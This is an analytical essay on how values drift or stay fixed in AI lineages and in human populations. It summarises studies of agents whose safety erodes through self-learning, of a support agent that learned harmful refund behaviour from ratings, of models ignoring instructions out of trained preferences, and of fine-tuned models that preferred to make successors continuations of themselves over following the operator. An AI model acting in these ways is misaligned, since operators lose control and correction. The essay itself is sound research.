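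The most natural explanation is that training had already given GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 a preference for privacy and security, and the comments gave them a reason to act on it. If so, what Saebo and colleagues call goal drift is partly a trained value outlasting a conflicting instruction. Some violations may have been mistakes. Without any comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to use the passwords as instructed, but a second check for planned violations didn't confirm that the failures were intentional. All the value pairs involved privacy or security, so the models might behave differently when choosing between, say, readable code and fast code.

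### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent can make its drift last by saving notes, writing tools for later use or retraining itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that do these things become less safe. Refusing harmful requests is only a rough sign of an agent's values, but developers train models to refuse them and want that behavior to continue.

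One of their agents, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and writing down strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes, it refused 54.4%. Its weights hadn't changed, so deleting the notes should restore the original behaviour. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

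Another agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Its goal of pleasing customers may have stayed the same, while its method became harmful to the business.

Retraining had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues followed models that set themselves coding problems and learned by solving them. Over 200 training steps, the models became steadily worse at handling harmful requests safely, although their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This training drift was hard to undo. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

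Their other results are less relevant to values. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests, often because a tool had a security flaw that the agent hadn't noticed. After a system rearranged its own workflow to score better on coding tasks, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Its new workflow generated several answers and picked the most detailed one, which was sometimes the most harmful.

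A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of self-improvement from chance. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each self-improving agent a twin that couldn't update itself. The agents were personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, with access to a fictional user's email, finances and health records. The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. But Das and colleagues had searched for tests that the twin would pass and the self-improving agent would fail, which explains much of why the twins had no failures.

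The fairer comparison includes every test tried during the search. In that comparison, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the twins failed 833 times (24%). Self-improvement still made the agents less safe, but by a much smaller margin. Most of the failures that Das and colleagues describe come from agents applying lessons too widely. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

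*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation complies with safety rules 1% less than the one before, compliance will be about 40% lower after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). This calculation assumes a steady decline, but the measured changes don't all follow that pattern. The models that trained on their own coding problems became less safe gradually, but the preference for gambling moved quickly and levelled off, and the customer-service agent collapsed all at once. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the longest run, in which an agent built on Qwen3-32B learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. The share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never fell back to its starting level.

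Those 800 steps were additions to one agent's experience, not 800 generations of agents. Experiments so far cover few generations, often only one, so nobody can yet tell whether losses usually compound, level off or come in sudden jumps.

### Traits that pass through training data

A lineage's values can also change when new models learn from the outputs of older ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on these numbers sometimes developed the same preference, which someone reading the training data for unwanted values would not have seen.

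Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile, at least in small open models. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%, with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

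Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test whether their explanation holds for those models. If the channel is as unstable as it appears in open models, it could pass on an unwanted trait but wouldn't reliably preserve a lineage's existing values. These experiments also cover only one generation of student models.

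### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In the studies of self-improving agents, safety declined as a by-product of learning to do tasks. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models decide what they should be like. Six models started with an empty system prompt and could write a new one, test it in conversation, and then adopt it, revise it or stop. In some runs they had no goal. In others they had to make themselves happier or better, and they decided what these words meant. Each model did nine runs, for a total of 54.

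Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided to stop in every run, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. The models that stopped more often were also more critical of their own proposals. Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected under 4%. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions. About 30% of the distinct words typically changed from one version to the next, but often the model only swapped one grand adjective for another.

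Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and remained through even the longest run. This supports MacAskill less than it appears to. The models could have written anything and kept writing the same values, but the same unchanged weights wrote every version. If a model's training makes it praise honesty, it will put honesty back whenever a draft leaves it out, much as an institution could consult a stored founder. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, not whether the models became more or less honest in practice.

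In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave opposed values to agents built on Claude Opus 5 and had them improve a program over 15 iterations. Some agents were told to be open to change, others to be conservative, to seek success or to serve others. Of two control groups, one was given no values and the other irrelevant text. Each group had ten runs. On a contest problem that involved drawing a polygon, the average scores of the most open and the most conservative agents were as follows.

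| | Values fixed | Agent may revise its values |
|---|---|---|
| Open to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservative | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst groups shrank to a third of its size. The agents that began with the best values did worse when they could revise those values. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the value statements grew to several times their original length and that most became highly specific to the task.

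The "values" in this experiment were largely advice about methods, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that agents who can change their values will come to resemble one another. Preferring bold changes to cautious ones is a way of writing better programs. All the agents were trying to get a high score, so they had reason to drop advice that didn't help. The experiment didn't test whether they would also give up the aim of scoring well.

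A model may soon be able to make such changes to its weights as well as its prompt. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed its own errors, edited the weights behind them without training, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 unseen problems. Such edits improve the model's method, but if values are scattered through the same weights, they could also change those values by accident, like the surgeon's training in the earlier example.

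### Choosing what a successor will be like

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, then asked them to choose how to design their successors. The dialogues, which contained no wishes or value judgements, taught some versions that they were their weights or the process currently running, and others that they were their model family, goal or preferences. Hao and Ho also found that these models more often resisted changes to whatever they had learned to regard as themselves.

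In one scenario, the model has built a more capable successor that has no goals yet, and will retire when the successor takes over. It can make the successor a continuation of itself, put the successor under its own authority, or have it follow the human operator. Models without the extra training chose the operator 96% of the time. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator 41% to 46% of the time, and made the successor their continuation about as often. A model that identified with its weights or its current process still chose the operator about 85% of the time, presumably because a new model could not have the same weights or process.

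All of these were answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The answers also depended on the options offered. In another scenario, the model could give its successor either its own preferences or different ones, with no option to obey the operator. Even the models without the extra training then chose to pass on their own preferences in about 98% of their answers.

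## What people would choose for themselves and for the beings they design

The ability to fix values in place makes them more stable only if someone uses it. No working technology for this exists yet, so predictions about what people would do are based on their likely motives, on history, and on surveys about related questions.

### Why people might fix their own values

The people in MacAskill's essay for Forethought fix their beliefs or preferences for different reasons. The zealot is sure that his religion is true, so he expects any future evidence against it to be misleading. Making himself certain protects him from losing his faith, which he now believes would be a terrible mistake. A believer with some doubts has less reason to make herself certain, because she thinks the evidence might be right.

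The extremist wants to prove his loyalty. Anyone can promise lifelong devotion to a party, but a member who makes his devotion irrevocable, and lets the party check that he has, offers much better proof. The practice could then spread to people who feel no zeal. Once half of a party's officials have made the change, the other half will look unreliable, and an ambitious official may follow simply to keep her job. MacAskill thinks ordinary people could face similar pressure over views that their community condemns, such as racism or communism. (Being unable to change can also help in dealing with rivals, which is a separate question.)

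The follower who wants to obey a religious teacher, and to go on wanting this, can stay that way without certainty or an irreversible procedure. He could undo the change at any time, but he would decide whether to do so by his present wishes, and one of them is to keep wanting to obey. The kind of agent Omohundro describes wouldn't need this extra wish, because any final value already gives it a reason to keep that value. People often want things without wanting to keep wanting them, as the reluctant smoker does, so the extra wish can make a difference for them.

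These people may fix less than they intend. If the extremist's party opposes free trade today and supports it in fifty years, he will support it too, because his irrevocable preference is for the party. The follower's conduct will change whenever his teacher's views change. A fixed loyalty to a person or institution makes a society's values only as stable as the values of that person or institution.

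Rulers have further motives, MacAskill argues, because staying in power helps them protect whatever they value. Liberals and fascists may each think it reckless to leave open the possibility of the other side taking over. If rulers could live for ever, self-interest alone would give them a reason to preserve the existing order. MacAskill also points to rulers who tried to entrench their values with cruder tools. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass.

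This history is good evidence that rulers want to fix other people's values, but weaker evidence that they would fix their own. Elizabeth, for example, wanted her subjects to conform, but she might not have given up her own freedom to change her mind.

### Why people might prefer to stay changeable

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that people would want to stay the same says people get bored and crave novelty. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, have very diverse aims, and the commenter sees no reason they would choose stability over exploration and continual transformation. Longevity researchers also hope to keep old brains able to learn. The commenter argues that immortals would have to keep adapting, because anyone who couldn't use current technology would drop out of the elite.

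Much of this concerns methods and experiences rather than final values. A man who tires of opera and takes up sailing may have wanted excitement all along, and an immortal could master every new machine while still wanting what she wanted at thirty. Someone could even lock in a love of novelty, and MacAskill explicitly includes values that contain a recipe for how they should change. The commenter's point is stronger for people who want to discover who else they could become, because they want their final values to change and won't lock them in while they feel this way.

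Even if most people preferred to explore rather than fix their values, the outcome would also depend on who holds power. If one person in a hundred disagrees and controls the government, his choice may matter more than everyone else's. And if people can fix their values at any time but never undo it, the number with fixed values may grow even if few people take the step in any one year.

The commenter also objects on technical grounds that a love of novelty is linked to many other parts of the human mind, so perhaps not even a superintelligent AI system could change only that trait and keep the subject human. The attempt might also be unsafe. The surgeon who trained herself not to mind blood had the same problem.

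There is some evidence of such side effects in ordinary life. MSUToday (2020), Michigan State University's news service, describes a study of people who wanted to improve themselves, for example by becoming more empathetic. As they changed, they also placed more importance on liberal ideas about how to treat others. William Chopik, one of the researchers, said the participants may not have intended this. The two changes may be partly the same change, so the study doesn't show whether a precise technology could separate them. If it couldn't, people would have a reason to avoid editing their values, but they would also find it harder to make just one value permanent, because they might have to freeze much of the rest of their mind too.

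### What people say about altering themselves

Surveys about drugs come closest to asking people whether they would edit their own values. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. In one online study, 357 people rated 19 traits (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014, *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*). People ranked self-confidence, empathy and kindness as most important to identity, and reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as least important (Mind Hacks, 2008, *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications*).

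People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental, and the concern they cited most was authenticity. The philosopher Thomas Douglas notes in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that they were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. In *Improved Cores Unwanted*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that people are also less eager to improve a belief through evidence the more it matters to their identity.

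If these answers are a good guide, many people would refuse to edit their deepest values. Those values would still change as they do now, as people age, spend time with others and hear new arguments. The studies were about enhancing traits, so they don't show whether people would take a drug that kept their present kindness exactly as it is.

The reluctance may also have little to do with identity, and perhaps people want a better memory more than they want to be kinder. One reader of Hanson's post considered himself well below average in kindness and empathy and had no desire for more of either. But an experiment with advertising slogans counts against that explanation. When a slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones. If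 people didn't want more of the trait, such a small change of wording shouldn't have mattered so much.

The same result suggests that the reluctance is easy to overcome. A church or party could tell its members that making their loyalty permanent would let them be who they really are. Members might agree to the change even if they thought it morally wrong. In Riis and colleagues' studies, how acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

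### Expecting to stay the same

People deciding whether to fix their values need some idea of how much those values would otherwise change, and they may underestimate it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion*. In their study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as hedonism, success and security. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, while others predicted the ratings they would give ten years later.

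Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much people expected to change with how much people ten years older remembered changing. For example, they compared 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories. People predicted less change than the older group remembered, with a standardised effect of −0.46, where zero would mean no difference. The gap was smaller among people aged 50 and over, at −0.34.

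This could be because people exaggerate how much they have changed in the past. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two measurements scored 0.52. In their own study of 7,519 people's personalities, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered traits, but 0.65 between present and predicted ones. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

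The psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, found this unconvincing. The two surveys used different personality questionnaires, and neither compared people's predictions with what later happened to them. He also pointed out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If you think you're as likely to become more outgoing as less, your best guess is your present score. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to allow for this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". Again, people predicted less change than they reported. Jarrett thought this only partly solved the problem, and Quoidbach and colleagues hadn't repeated the check for values.

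In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) measured the values and personalities of 155 college students twice, a year apart, and of 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On average, the students changed considerably more than they had predicted (a gap of 0.72 standard deviations). They also remembered less change than had taken place (a gap of 0.51), so memory isn't as accurate as Quoidbach and colleagues supposed.

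The students were worst at predicting declines. Those whose personality ratings got worse over the year had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings fell by about 12 points.

Some of this "actual" change may be noise. If a student ticks 6 one year and 7 the next for no particular reason, that counts as change, but a prediction made minutes after the first rating contains less of this error. The general pattern didn't appear on one of the two personality questionnaires, the one people answered more consistently over two weeks (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.80 for the other). People probably underestimate how much their values will change, but by less than these figures suggest.

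This mistake could make people less likely to fix their values out of zeal and more likely to do so under social pressure. A woman who expects to keep her values anyway has little reason to pay for a procedure that keeps them. She also has little reason to refuse it if her employer demands it, because she thinks she would be giving up nothing.

### Choosing for later selves

Someone who could predict her future values perfectly would still have to decide how much weight to give them against her present ones. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate that summarises his book of the same name. His own example was whether to adopt a child. Many people who don't much want children come to value parenthood above almost everything once they have them. Emigrants also tend to take on some of the values of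 their new country.

Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides for all of them, much as a government decides for its citizens, and later passes that power to the next self. It must give some weight to future selves because they will live with the result. If past selves made sacrifices for it, it may owe them some weight too. Pettigrew doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should get, though he thinks the present one might be allowed a little more.

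Suppose a woman rates a life without children 6 out of 10 and life as a parent 4, but would rate parenthood 9 if she adopted. If we ignore her past selves and give her later self's rating a weight of *w*, adopting has a combined score of 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, which is more than 6 when *w* is above 0.4. In that case, she can reasonably adopt a child even though she doesn't currently want one.

This account has an awkward result when applied to fixing values, because a person can guarantee her later self's approval by deciding what that self will approve of. Suppose a believer rates a life of permanent faith 9 and a life in which she loses her faith 5. If she makes her faith permanent, her later self will also rate that life 9. If she stays open and loses it, her later self may be content and rate her life 8. However the two selves' ratings are weighted, the first life scores 9 and the second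 at most 8, so on this account she should make her faith permanent.

The same reasoning could justify a complete change of values. If a procedure would make her perfectly happy to collect stones, her later self would rate that life 10, and she should choose it if she gives later selves enough weight. Giving weight to future selves therefore favours neither stability nor change once people can decide what those selves will be like. Debts to past selves might favour stability a little, since they give people a reason not to discard what they once worked for. These arguments concern how people ought to choose, and people may choose quite differently.

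### One funeral at a time

Concerns about authenticity apply less to designed beings, because a new being has no earlier self to betray. Someone who would never take a drug to change her own kindness may still be willing to choose how kind her child will be. The makers of an AI system can't avoid influencing its values, because any training will do so.

MacAskill worries that parents will design children to share their morals. His worry draws on the physicist Max Planck's idea that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People often sum this up as science advancing "one funeral at a time".

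Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died while still doing research, at a median age of 61, and 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

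After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the decrease. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations, and there was none for papers in the bottom quarter. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research.

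So the deaths of eminent scientists do seem to help science change direction, but perhaps not for the reason Planck gave. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier tests found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The eminent scientists also did not appear to keep outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. Many of the newcomers were therefore probably established researchers who saw an opportunity, rather than a new generation that had learned to think differently.

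This distinction separates two of the technologies in MacAskill's argument. Immortality would keep leading figures in place, and the study gives some reason to expect this to slow change. Designing the next generation would affect how new minds form, which the study didn't test. But outsiders were slower to enter subfields where the dead scientist's collaborators formed a close-knit group, or where key collaborators could restrict access to funding and journals. This hints that successors who closely share a leader's outlook may be able to preserve it after the leader has gone, and designed successors could share it much more closely. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings even to other sciences, so any lesson for morality is tentative.

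### Many designers

Planck's argument is about one society whose older members choose the views of its younger ones. Many designers with different aims could produce a wider range of minds than birth does. Children have human brains, inherit genes from two parents, and pick up views from schools and friends, which limits how far a family's descendants will differ from their neighbours. A monastic order could design novices with a love of silence that no human child has ever had, while another community might design people who can't bear to be alone.

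Each community can pass on its values faithfully while the differences between communities grow. Suppose 10,000 beings each have a different set of values. Each generation, every being replaces itself with one exact copy, and one in a hundred also makes an additional being with values nobody has had before. About 99% of successors have the same values as their makers. After 50 generations, all 10,000 original sets still exist, along with about 6,400 new ones (10,000 × 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 16,400). Faithful copying helps variety accumulate here because nothing dilutes the new values once they appear.

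Distance could help preserve these differences. The LessWrong commenter argues that settlements around different stars couldn't communicate often enough to keep one another from diverging. That matters less if every settlement carries copies of the same founders, who could stay alike without communicating. Settlements that carry copies of different founders could likewise stay different.

Having many designers may not produce much variety, though. The models in Stroganov's experiment, for instance, all wrote similar values into their own instructions. A few companies might also make most AI systems, or social pressure might lead most parents to choose the same morals for their children.

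The example with 10,000 beings also leaves out competition. In it, every set of values survives because every being replaces itself exactly once, whatever it values. If some values led their holders to make more copies than others did, the added variety would increase the scope for selection.

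## Selection among groups with fixed and changeable traits

A society's values can change without any of its members changing theirs, as the earlier example of two lineages showed. Suppose 90% of a population holds values A and stays the same size, while the other 10% holds values B and grows by 5% per period. Every member passes on its values perfectly. The two groups are about the same size after 45 periods, and after 100 periods about 94% of the population holds B.

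### Selection and transmission

The Price equation, the basis of the forecasts in the gambling experiment, separates this kind of change from change within lineages. The population geneticist George Price found it in the early 1970s. Let *z* be a number that measures some trait, *f* a member's fitness and *f̄* the average fitness. In the form Harris uses, the equation is

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*).

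The selection term is the covariance, Cov, which is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. In the transmission term, *z*′ is the average value of the trait among a member's successors, so *z*′ − *z* is the difference between that average and the member's own value. The transmission term averages this difference across members, weighting each member by the number of successors it leaves.

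In the example, let *z* be 1 for holders of B and 0 for holders of A, so the average of *z* is B's share. Average fitness in the first period is 1.005. The selection term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05/1.005, or about 0.0045, which takes B from 10% to 10.45%. The transmission term is zero because everyone copies perfectly. The shift is slow at first because B has few holders, and it reaches about 1.2 percentage points per period when the groups are equal in size.

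Now suppose B's holders copy their values less well, so that 1% of their successors in each period take up A instead, and nobody moves the other way. The number of people with B then grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, per period, and B's share levels off at 79%. If 5% switch to A, the factor is 0.9975 and B slowly disappears, even though its holders still leave more successors than anyone else. B disappears whenever the switching rate is above about 4.8%. So a group that grows quickly may have to keep its values to win, and fixing them would help it. The LessWrong critic's argument considers only what a group loses by being unable to change.

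Price's equation also shows what happens if every lineage is locked. When *z* is fitness itself and copying is perfect, average fitness rises in each period by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. The variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. Harris derives this result, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The rise stops when only the fittest type is left. Lineages locked in their whole design would therefore produce a society dominated by the best of the original designs. That society could not improve any further, whereas a changeable lineage could if its changes were good ones.

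### Twenty agents that never changed

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) produced such a shift with AI agents. Each population consisted of 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, they solved arithmetic problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it was fined 500 for a wrong answer. In another, there was no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

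Pilgrim and colleagues replaced each bankrupt agent in the market with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the rules, remembered earlier rounds or could edit its own prompt.

In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Answers shrank because an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, prompts in this market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the remaining agents descended from a single founder.

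Inaccuracy spread in the token market even though it wasn't directly rewarded. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy, so selection for using fewer tokens also favoured less accurate agents. The selection term in Price's equation requires only that a trait covary with fitness, so a trait can spread without helping anyone grow. A value could spread in the same way if the people who held it happened to share a profitable habit.

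Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with no money and removed two agents at random each round, which left only transmission and luck. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs that could be chance. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to ask for more careful work each time. If so, the rewriting produced about half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes, and selection produced the rest. In the token market, selection would have had to overcome the same tendency.

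The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the prompts mostly described ways of working. It is good evidence that selection can quickly change a population of AI agents that neither learn nor plan, but only indirect evidence about final values.

### When changeability pays

Suppose a lineage's whole design is locked in. It multiplies by 1.10 in a normal period but by only 0.80 in a disrupted one, for example when a new technology temporarily makes its way of life obsolete. A changeable lineage adapts and multiplies by 1.08 in every period. It grows slightly less than the locked-in lineage in normal periods because it spends resources on research, retraining and checking its own changes.

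Growth multiplies from period to period, so the right comparison is between average logarithms. If a fraction *q* of periods is disrupted, the two lineages keep pace when

(1 − *q*) log 1.10 + *q* log 0.80 = log 1.08,

which gives a *q* of about 5.8%. The locked lineage gains about 2% on its rival in a normal period and loses 26% in a disrupted one, so it needs about 16 normal periods to make up for each disruption. Starting from equal sizes, the lineages compare as follows after 100 periods.

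| Periods disrupted | Larger lineage | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Locked | 6.3 |
| 2% | Locked | 3.3 |
| 10% | Changeable | 3.9 |
| 20% | Changeable | 93 |

The LessWrong comment is right about the lower half of this table but not the upper half. Which half applies depends on how often the world changes in ways that matter, and that rate may itself change. Disruptions might be frequent while AI systems are inventing new technologies, then become rare as technological maturity approaches. The critics would then be right about the early period and MacAskill about the later one, provided that any locked lineages had survived until then.

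The model assumes that normal conditions return after each disruption. If they never returned, the locked lineage would shrink by 20% in every later period, and even a thousandfold lead over its rival would be gone after about 23 periods. A single disruption that killed everyone who couldn't adapt would wipe out the locked lineage, however rare such disruptions were. All these figures are for lineages that can't change anything about themselves, so they may greatly overstate the disadvantage of fixing final values alone.

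The success of a changeable lineage also depends on how often it changes. Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler studied this in a 2005 paper, *Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments*. Organisms in their model can take several forms, each suited to a different environment. They might sense which environment they are in and respond, or switch form at random, so that some of their offspring are always ready for a different environment. Sensing uses resources all the time, even when nothing has changed, so random switching can do better when the environment changes rarely. The best rate of switching then matches the rate at which the environment changes.

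A stripped-down case shows why. Suppose two environments alternate, each lasting 50 generations, and offspring of the wrong form die. If a fraction *m* of offspring switch form in each generation, the lineage loses that fraction 50 times while the environment stays the same. When the environment changes, only those that have just switched survive. Over the whole cycle, the lineage keeps a fraction

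*m*(1 − *m*)⁵⁰

of the offspring it would have had if none had died. This is greatest when *m* is about 2%, or one in fifty. A lineage that switches at a rate of 0.1% ends each cycle about 8 times smaller than one that uses the best rate, because too few of its members are ready for the change. At 20%, it ends about 2,550 times smaller, because it has thrown away so many offspring for nothing. A lineage that never switches dies out at the first change.

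### How bacteria set their rate of change

Biologists have observed that mutation rates evolve too. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from the same ancestor, in flasks with limited sugar. In 1997, Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported that "mutators", strains that mutate roughly ten to a hundred times as often as normal, had taken over three of the twelve populations within 10,000 generations.

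A mutator gene, which raises the mutation rate, makes a lineage of bacteria more likely to acquire another mutation that helps it live on sugar, though the gene itself gives no such help. Because these bacteria reproduce by copying themselves, the two mutations stay together, and the mutator gene spreads with the useful one. As in the token market, a trait becomes common because it accompanies something advantageous.

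A high mutation rate can help bacteria adapt to one environment but leave them worse prepared for the next. In *Costs and Benefits of High Mutation Rates* (2001), Antoine Giraud and colleagues followed normal strains of *E. coli* and mutators, which have a high mutation rate, as they colonised the guts of mice. The mutators did better at first because they adapted faster, but they lost this advantage once the bacteria were well adapted. By then they had also picked up mutations that were harmless in the gut but often harmful elsewhere. When the researchers moved the bacteria to new mice, the mutators competed less well.

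Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so organisms have evolved extensive ways to prevent them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give error rates in *The Selfish Machine*, a paper about whether evolution is a good guide to the future of AI. Basic DNA copying makes an error at about one position in 100,000, but proofreading and repair generally lower the rate in animals, plants and fungi to no more than one in ten billion. For a genome of three billion positions, that reduces the errors per copy from 30,000 to less than one. Mutators are often strains in which part of this repair system has broken.

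Some errors still remain. Removing the last few would take time and energy, and a lineage that never made errors would have no new variants when it needed them.

### The error threshold

There is also a limit to how much change a lineage can survive. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked it out in 1971. Suppose one genome reproduces σ times as fast as the average of its competitors, has *L* positions, and suffers an error at each position with probability *u*. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, so the genome persists only if

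σ(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1, or roughly *u* < ln(σ)/*L*.

Above this error threshold, the fittest genome disappears, replaced by its own faulty copies. If it reproduces twice as fast as its competitors and has 10,000 positions, it can tolerate about one error per 14,000 positions copied. With a million positions, it can tolerate only about one per 1.4 million. The same limit applied to values B in the earlier example, where a 5% growth advantage could offset the loss of at most 4.8% of successors.

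Longer instructions need more accurate copying, and this probably holds for values as well. A religious order might grow 5% faster than its neighbours because its members keep a rule with 100 articles, and lose the whole advantage if even one article changes. For selection to preserve the rule, each article could change in no more than about one in 2,000 handovers. If the rule had only one article, that limit would be a hundred times higher, about one in 20.

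Designs also differ in how much they suffer from small errors. Harris describes a model in which fitness is highest for some ideal combination of traits and falls away on every side, like the ground around the top of a hill. If there are two traits, a population on such a hill grows in the long run by a factor of

*f*ₘₐₓ × 2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)),

where *f*ₘₐₓ is the fitness at the top and ν is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the width of the hill. Take a hill that is twice as high as its neighbour and only as wide as a typical mutation. It gives a factor of 2 × 0.38, or 0.76. The neighbour, half as high and ten times as wide, gives 0.90. The population on the lower hill wins because its offspring mostly land somewhere tolerable. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

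A lineage that can't copy itself reliably may therefore do best with values that still work when its successors get them slightly wrong. Reliable copying lets a lineage keep more demanding values, which is another advantage of stability.

### Evolving the ability to evolve

Selection can favour a high mutation rate that is useful now, as it did in Lenski's flasks, but it is less obvious that it could favour an ability that will be useful only later. *Evolutionary Connectionism*, a 2015 paper on how evolution alters its own workings, examines whether organisms can evolve to develop in ways that suit them to environments they have never encountered. If evolution finds only what worked in the past, any ability to adapt to future environments seems to be a matter of luck.

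In *Experimental Evolution of Evolvability* (2025), Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch repeatedly between two states, one that produces cellulose and one that doesn't. Lineages that failed to switch in time died out, and copies of successful lineages replaced them. Some lineages evolved a short stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, and these mutations switched the bacteria from one state to the other.

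Selection in this experiment acted on whole lineages, according to how reliably they had changed when they had to. The same two states kept recurring, so the bacteria had in effect evolved to expect a familiar change, and the experiment doesn't show that they could prepare for a wholly new one. It does show that different parts of a lineage's DNA can change at different rates, since these bacteria changed very fast at one site while copying the rest accurately. An agent that fixed its final values but kept revising its methods would have a similar design.

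The models and the evidence from bacteria both suggest that selection often favours an intermediate rate of change. A lineage that never changes does badly if the world changes often enough, but one that changes too much loses what made it successful. But the critics' argument holds only if the best rate is above zero for final values in particular.

### How values differ from genes

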